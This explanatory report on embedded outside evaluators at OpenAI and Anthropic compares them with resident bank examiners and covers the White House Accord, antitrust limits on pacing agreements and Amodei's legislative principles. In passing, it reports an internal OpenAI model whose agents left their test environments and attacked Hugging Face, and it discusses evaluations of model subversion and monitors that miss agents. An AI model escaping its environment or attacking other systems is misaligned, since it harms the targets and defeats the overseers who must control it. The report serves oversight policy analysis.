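OpenAI comes closest on publication, since Anthropic also keeps a right to redact. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious exception, since it would cover a model like the one behind the July attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a serious problem in such a model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

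The gap is much wider on staff, subject and duration. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence, because Transluce hopes to do more work inside OpenAI and has no obvious reason to play down what it received. Apollo's title, which describes a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, also suggests that Apollo considers the process unfinished.

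OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi thinks that is plausible, but he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and takes this as a sign that the company was backing away from it. The assessments can support the Accord commitments even if OpenAI was backing away from the promise, since independent assessment of a company's safety controls does not necessarily require anything like an employee's access.

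### Objections from researchers

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four really seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because staff can point out what outside researchers are missing. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

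Slack matters because staff discuss problems there before anyone writes a formal report, and some problems never get one. Assessors with only documents and monitoring records see what the company decided to record. If they could search staff conversations, they might find early warnings like those in May and ask about them.

Three of the sharpest critics had worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them. Zvi writes that the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during a safety collaboration with outsiders. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators.

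Korbak argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He now regards Altman's September statement as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says he saw outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He says he asked colleagues why they were having these discussions when Altman had already publicly promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

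According to Zvi, all three think the structure of the agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. OpenAI fired all three, so they may have personal reasons to criticise it, but readers can check most of the restrictions they object to in the assessors' own announcements. The three also give an inside account of how OpenAI approached the negotiations.

The firings could make the assessments less useful, because employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside researchers may be more guarded with Apollo and Transluce, whatever the official rules allow. Zvi raises this possibility without assuming that the firings were unjustified. Even a fair dismissal could have this effect if other staff were unsure what contact was permitted.

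Mother Jones questions whether the assessments are independent, since OpenAI can approve team members in many cases, choose whom they interview and set different terms for each organisation. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Approving team members need not compromise their independence if OpenAI really does screen only for security risks and conflicts of interest. Choosing the interviewees is harder to reconcile with independence because it affects what evidence the assessors get.

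### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can use a set process to get official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

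Standards are lacking, and nobody has much experience of letting outsiders work among a frontier company's secrets, so OpenAI might want to start with pilots and see what goes wrong. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the agreements differ from Altman's promise. OpenAI knows what its own employees can see and could have used that as its standard without waiting for the rest of the industry. Anthropic had done roughly this with METR a month earlier.

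The right to request more interviews helps only if OpenAI usually agrees. Transluce plans to publish its requests for access and OpenAI's answers, which will provide some evidence of how generous the company is with access. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Zvi quotes, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow" but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step towards broader ones. That seems right, since OpenAI had no legal obligation to admit any of these organisations and all four have relevant expertise. But as of November, OpenAI had not given them what Altman promised.

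### How scope can decide a finding

Even an assessor with complete editorial freedom can report only on what it could examine. Suppose METR's new agreement had been in force in July, METR had spent the month studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack had come from a different run. METR could have searched the run it was studying without missing anything, found nothing alarming and truthfully said so, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents were attacking another company. Anyone who took that report as evidence that OpenAI's models were under control would have been wrong.

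The largest run is still a sensible place to start, because it probably involves some of OpenAI's most advanced methods. If METR found serious misbehaviour there that OpenAI's monitors had missed, readers would have reason to worry about every other run that used similar training and the same monitors. Finding none would be less informative, because the other runs could still have problems that this one lacked.

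Some questions are too broad for any of the four assignments. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An assessor would have to examine many projects, and how managers responded to each incident, to confirm or refute this. Apollo might find relevant evidence in its work on internal use, but its agreement covers only subversion in particular models and periods.

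Zvi points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. For example, Pachocki has written that OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed". METR will be able to see what happened in one run that went ahead, but not whether OpenAI should have postponed that run or has started another.

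Transluce may get a little closer in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. The assessment could show whether OpenAI acts on its own warnings before a launch, but they have not finalised the details.

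## What resident bank examiners show about supervision from inside

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. American regulators have done this for decades, so economists have been able to measure what supervision achieves, and officials have investigated several cases in which it failed.

### How bank examiners work

Three federal agencies employ bank examiners: the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks. Federal Reserve officials in Washington set examination policy, which staff at 12 regional Reserve Banks carry out, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*.

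A bank with at least $100 billion in assets has a dedicated team of examiners. The Federal Reserve says these teams regularly meet managers, read internal risk reports and draw on the work of the bank's own auditors. Examiners also study the same subject at several banks at once to compare the banks. Federal law lets examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, so the bank cannot put awkward subjects off limits.

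Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, explain how a finding can become an order:

1. Examiners usually start with a "matter requiring attention", a written description of the problem that generally includes a timetable for fixing it. The bank writes a plan, and the examiners approve it and track progress.
2. They can also use a memorandum of understanding, a broader agreement that is still informal.
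3. If the bank does not fix the problem in time, the regulator can issue a formal order, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

The public generally learns only about formal orders. Examiners' ratings of banks are confidential, and so are most of their findings.

In 2026 regulators narrowed what examiners can demand. The new rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC and FDIC say in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Examiners can still comment on weak procedures, but a bank has to act only if the weakness threatens serious financial harm or breaks the law. Opponents argued that weak procedures are an early sign of financial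 trouble, and the agencies replied that this did not match their experience. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

### When the supervisors left

In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls, which mostly made home loans) in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. It offered its staff little help with relocating, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, leaving two field agents to watch almost 500 S&Ls. A few years later, the norm was at most three S&Ls per supervisor.

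Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment. It had nothing to do with the health of the local S&Ls, and the rules they had to follow stayed the same. The researchers compared federally chartered S&Ls in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move:

effect of lost supervision = (change inside the district) − (change outside it).

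The S&Ls that lost their supervisors moved into riskier property lending. On average, such loans' share of their assets rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at S&Ls elsewhere, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Accounting tricks slightly improved their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, so their own figures made them look safer. Without those tricks, their capital fell by about 1% of assets compared with S&Ls elsewhere.

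In early 1986, other districts lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund around $5.4 billion. They call this estimate naive because it applies the pattern of failures in the rest of the country to the district's extra risks.

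The finding that supervision restrained these lenders is well supported. The obvious alternative explanation is the region's oil and property boom, but similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. S&Ls in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, although neither state depended much on oil.

The experiment applies only partly to AI evaluators, however. S&L examiners at the time only checked the books, while supervisors, a separate group, could judge the quality of loans and press a board of directors to make changes. Most of the people who resigned were on the supervisory side, though the number of examinations also fell by 28%. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of losing people who can press for changes, but much weaker evidence about the effect of adding people who can only report.

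### What closer attention achieves

Hirtle and colleagues studied supervised banks that received different amounts of attention. Each regional Reserve Bank spends more time on the largest banks in its district, and a bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that the five largest banks in a district received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

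The researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar, lower-ranked banks in other districts. The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with earnings that were 9% to 10% less volatile. The banks with closer supervision were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

This evidence is weaker than the S&L experiment because the matched banks may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe, such as how much competition they faced. Federal Reserve employees wrote both studies, and the Federal Reserve has an interest in showing that supervision works.

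The two results on growth can both be right. S&Ls with almost no supervision rushed into markets they barely knew, whereas the matched banks all had supervisors who could discourage that. For AI, this suggests that good evaluators might make development safer without making it much slower. That should reassure companies, but people who want to slow development can't count on evaluators to do so.

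### Deference in New York

In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its performance before the financial crisis. He found that its culture was too risk-averse for it to respond quickly to new problems. Some employees thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had been less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them.

One supervisor called this regulatory capture, meaning that the banks had won over the people supposed to oversee them: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim told ProPublica that senior Fed officers had asked him to remove the quotation and he had refused. The story appears in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

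Beim's report records what staff believed, so it does not establish how common deference was. But these supervisors worked for a public body with legal authority over the banks. Karpf worries that AI evaluators will want jobs at the company. Beim's report suggests that evaluators could become deferential even without that temptation, and three weeks is only half the length of Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI.

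### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $212 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested its customers' deposits, most of them uninsured, in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also found that supervisors had seen many of the problems and failed to make SVB fix them. The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The delays were long:

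- Examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022.
- In November 2021 they issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but left its liquidity rating at satisfactory. Other supervisors had confirmed that rating a few months earlier, and staff doubted that they could reasonably change it so soon.
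- They spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before acting. In 2021, staff dropped a planned agreement on SVB's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not support it. Yet in 2022, their superiors in Washington rated the regional programme for large banks "Strong".

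In bank failures before SVB's, many examiners had also identified the main risks but had not acted in time, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, quoted in the review.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later commissioned another review of SVB from the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reports the review's preliminary finding that staff knew about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 but thought doing nothing was safer than making a wrong decision. This is plausible, but Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary report assesses three earlier government reviews, so it provides little independent confirmation. Policy analysts also questioned the firm's independence, according to American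 Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*.

The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports Bowman's later claim that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB from 2019 onwards addressed its core financial risks. But the Federal Reserve's own list includes the six liquidity findings and one on interest rate models, which concerned the risks that brought the bank down. These findings were mostly about the bank's plans and models, which may be what Bowman meant.

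Bowman wants examiners to focus on serious financial risks and says her reforms will make examinations fairer and better at spotting risk. She has also cut staff. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*, a Wall Street Journal story, cites people who say supervisors sidelined some examiners after banks complained to her. Senators demanded an explanation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026). If the allegation is true, the examiners' legal authority did not protect them from their superiors.

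### Bank examiners and AI evaluators compared

| | Bank examiners | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Banks must admit them | Companies admit them by agreement |
| Selection | The regulator assigns them | The company chooses the organisation |
| Payment | The regulator pays them, partly from compulsory fees in some agencies | Donations fund METR, and Transluce takes no payment |
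| Rotation | Staff at large banks rotate | No published requirement |
| Standards | Detailed rules, manuals and common rating scales | None settled |
| Power to compel change | Orders, fines and limits on growth | None |
| Publicity | Most findings stay confidential | Evaluators can publish conclusions, with redactions |

SVB's supervisors had strong powers but used them too late, while METR has no such powers at Anthropic. In practice, Anthropic can read METR's findings and carry on as before, as a bank can with the comments on weak procedures that examiners may still make under the 2026 rule.

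**Selection and payment.** Banks have some choice of regulator because they can switch between state and national charters. Hirtle and colleagues cite research finding that banks that switch typically get better ratings from their new supervisors. But a bank that dislikes a finding must still pay its supervisory fees. AI companies have much more choice, since they can replace a strict evaluator or stop having one.

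In Global Security Mag, Krell counted rotating staff among the strengths of bank supervision. The S&L experiment supports this view, since the supervisors who arrived in 1986 did not know the institutions and still stopped the extra risk-taking. But the new team that took over SVB in 2021 inherited the bank's good ratings and was slow to lower them. Newcomers are most useful when they feel free to overrule their predecessors. The number of people supervising SVB also grew from about 8 to 20, but the larger team did not reach a decision faster.

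Common rules let examiners compare banks and tell a bank exactly what it has violated. Evaluators at AI companies mostly cannot do either yet. But a common measure can mislead. One standard ratio made Silicon Valley Bank's funding look stable because it counted most ordinary deposits as dependable, even though the bank's deposits were concentrated in large, uninsured accounts. AI changes faster than banking, so evaluators would need to keep checking that their tests still measure the right things.

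AI evaluators are clearly better placed than bank examiners to make their findings public. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of automated research twice in 2026. Customers and investors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) could not read the examiners' findings about it. The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* says that the Fed released its files only because SVB's failure was exceptional.

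Secrecy makes some sense in banking, because news that a bank is short of cash could start a run that destroys it. AI companies don't face this risk because they have no depositors, and redactions can protect their trade secrets without hiding every finding.

The right to publish can also reduce what evaluators get to see while access is voluntary. A bank has to open its books whatever it thinks of the examiner, but an AI company can show less to someone who might embarrass it. Only a legal right of entry would let evaluators publish freely without risking their access.

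### What AI companies could copy from banking

Bank supervision supports the claim that outsiders can have access to a company's secrets for years without ruining its business, and that supervisors with authority reduce risk. But access alone is not enough to rely on, since SVB's supervisors had access, legal powers and a list of the bank's faults, and still did not get the faults fixed in time.

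AI companies could copy one part of bank supervision without waiting for legislation. An evaluator's finding could work like a matter requiring attention, with a description of the problem, a plan from the company and a date for fixing it. If the company missed the date, the evaluator could say so publicly, which bank examiners usually cannot do. This would make it harder for a known problem to stay open for a year without anyone outside noticing, though it would not force the company to act.

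## The White House Accord, competition law and proposed legislation

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for slower progress, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The accord commits several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main rivals to outside assessment, but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

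### What the six companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Amodei. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

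1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
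4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The first layer applies during training, so it would cover an internal research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The third layer is much weaker than what Amodei had proposed. If a company intends to monitor only one in ten of its internal agents, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended, although nobody monitors the other nine. METR's team at Anthropic could probably do the job the accord describes, but a consulting firm that visits once a year could do it too.

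The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance services, so it could benefit from strict rules about who qualifies. Without such rules, though, a company could hire the auditor it expected to be most lenient.

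Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

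### Deadlines and enforcement

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. But he opposed a broad slowdown because America's adversaries would keep going, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

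The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, after the task force met the companies, the White House published the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
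| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, since it must have an auditor by the new year. But there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the auditor may start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit.

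The accord could still gain some indirect legal weight. On the day the White House published the deadlines, the Justice Department issued a memo on how companies should use AI within existing law. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo cites the accord's call for rigorous internal controls, while stating that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI. A company that had signed the accord and then neglected its controls might find it harder to persuade prosecutors that it had behaved responsibly, though this would matter only after something had gone wrong.

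### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, have committed to hiring outside auditors by a December deadline. None of the three appears to have matched Anthropic's promise of employee-like access, though Google and Meta took part in METR's trial early in 2026. xAI did not take part.

Their leaders have said more about safety checks than about slowing down. Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposals, and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety with OpenAI and Anthropic for several weeks. The three were working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the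 company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may have trained the four models before Hassabis endorsed pacing, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the idea, though they make any slowdown hard to see from outside.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and praised its controls and audits, but did not commit Meta to a slower pace. Musk agreed with Amodei in September but expected research to continue at the same speed. So all three companies have accepted some form of outside audit, but none has made a specific promise about pace.

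### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Any of these companies can legally slow down by itself. The trouble starts if they agree to do it together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts apply one of two tests:

- **Per se illegality.** Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets or restricting output, are so harmful that courts condemn them without examining their effects. A good motive is no defence.
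- **The rule of reason.** If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

A court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because customers would get better models later than they would under competition. Arguing that the agreement improves safety might not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

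AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would still compete on price and would slow down only as part of a joint safety programme. Holland & Knight thinks that companies that invest in safety research together but set their own development schedules are in a much stronger legal position than companies that promise each other to slow down.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on behalf of people who pay for the companies' chatbots. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

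The plaintiffs say Amodei made the offer in his essay and his rivals accepted it that day. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would require a waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

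The case is weakest on whether there was an agreement to slow down. An executive can agree with a rival that slowing down is necessary without promising to do it, and Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which will be difficult because Google kept releasing models and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Still, the suit gives executives a reason to be vague about pacing in public, which makes it harder to hold them to a promise.

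### Safer and riskier cooperation

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws the line roughly between technical information about threats and decisions about what to sell and when.

| Kind of cooperation | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports, vulnerabilities and defences | Lower, if companies leave out commercial plans |
| Testing models jointly | Lower, if the testing needs the cooperation and each company decides what to do with the results |
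| Setting common safety standards | Depends on who writes them and whether they keep competitors out |
| Agreeing on training limits, capabilities or release dates | Higher, because these are things on which the companies compete |

Suppose OpenAI discovers how its agents left their test environments and sends Google and Anthropic the warning signs and a fix. Each company checks its own systems and decides what to change. No company learns a rival's prices, launch dates or training plans, and customers get safer products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. The AI companies have some experience with this kind of cooperation. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from April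 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

Now suppose the same three companies each plan to release a better model in January, but agree to wait until June. Each subscriber values the better model at an extra $5 a month, so the five-month delay costs each of them $25. If 10 million subscribers win a class action, the damages are $250 million, which the Sherman Act triples to $750 million. If the court applied the per se rule, it would not matter whether the companies had sincerely used the five months for safety work.

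Common standards fall between these examples. If companies publish a shared test for whether an agent can escape its environment, and each decides how to respond to the results, the antitrust risk is fairly low. If they agree not to release any model that fails, the test becomes a limit on output. It could also keep out newcomers. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its rivals' models reach the market.

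The accord's signatories have to be careful about competition law when they meet to develop standards. White House support would not by itself protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it.

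### Exemptions and official assurances

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in remarks he described as personal that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the government's dealings with AI companies. Two leading enforcers from the Biden administration, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, did not think companies needed an exemption to make their products safe.

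The Justice Department was more open to reassuring companies. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said in September that it was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Companies could also ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance or such letters would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition.

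Mondaq points out that guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, although courts may find it persuasive. A letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint research ventures receive some protection and courts judge them by the rule of reason, but Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing.

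Altman is therefore probably right that companies can discuss safety without an exemption, but only Congress could reliably protect a firm agreement on pace from private lawsuits. Congress could also avoid the problem by ordering each company to slow down, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei chose the second route and outlined a law for frontier companies. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, gives a detailed account of his five principles:

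1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
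3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators employee-like access.
4. **A waiting period.** For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to improve the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period.
5. **Capability thresholds.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the levels.

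The first two principles build on a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. That framework already included regular risk reports, outside testing and a government power to block models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The principles mainly add compulsory embedding of evaluators and direct limits on the speed of development.

The third principle would go further than the accord. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report on the essay, quotes Amodei as wanting evaluators to judge whether a company's safety practices work as described and also whether they are adequate. An evaluator who judges adequacy could criticise the company that monitors one agent in ten.

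The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in recursive self-improvement. If a company finished training a model on 1 January, a 90-day rule would keep it out of capabilities research until the beginning of April. In the meantime, researchers could study the new model and would continue to use its predecessor to develop others. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is only 14 days. A law would have to define "much more capable" carefully, or a company could avoid the rule by training a series of models that were each only slightly better than the last.

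Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on training compute, which become looser as better methods produce the same capability from less computing power. But compute is easier to measure. A regulator could count the operations in a training run, whereas Anthropic abandoned its old safety levels partly because its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Amodei proposes no specific values, so the fifth principle is mostly a plan for setting a limit on the pace of development.

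He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with the rules. OpenAI published a competing proposal within hours. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role. This approach would be faster if Congress did nothing, but it depends on the kind of agreement that competition law makes risky.

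### Established companies and the power of the regulator

Ferguson suspects that large AI companies want regulation as a barrier against challengers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, likewise objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Anthropic responded in June by proposing to exempt smaller companies. Its framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget would be exempt no matter how large its models were. But a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would probably cross the spending threshold long before its income matched Anthropic's. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the required tests.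 If the law imposed the slowdown directly, companies would no longer need the antitrust exemption, which Ferguson found most suspicious when combined with regulation.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that nobody would check the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports him as saying that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government that can block any frontier model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or favour one that cooperates politically. Trump's public attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to slow AI development make this risk more than theoretical.

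Amodei compares his plan to the regulation of aircraft and medicines, where agencies have similar power to keep products off the market and companies can challenge their decisions in court. AI legislation could require the regulator to publish its reasons and give companies a quick appeal. These protections would limit abuse of this power, though a company might win its appeal only after its rivals had moved ahead. Regulators can also be too slow to use ample powers, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were.

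Several critics think the plan would leave companies too free. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can reliably tell which models are dangerous, and fear that companies would carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". Zvi expects that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another that it uses as its real policy.

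These objections are strongest against the first two principles, which depend on regulators understanding the models. The waiting period needs less expertise because it applies even if nobody has found anything wrong. It would slow the feedback loop somewhat, but 90 days is little time to find a flaw that a model's behavior conceals.

### Bills before Congress

Amodei has written principles but not a bill, and he promised to make getting as many of them as possible into law one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the principles but does not expect Anthropic to follow through. He says the only federal bill it has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only if catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's record is better in the states, where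 it has supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. Its response to a strong federal bill would be better evidence of its intentions than further statements of principle.

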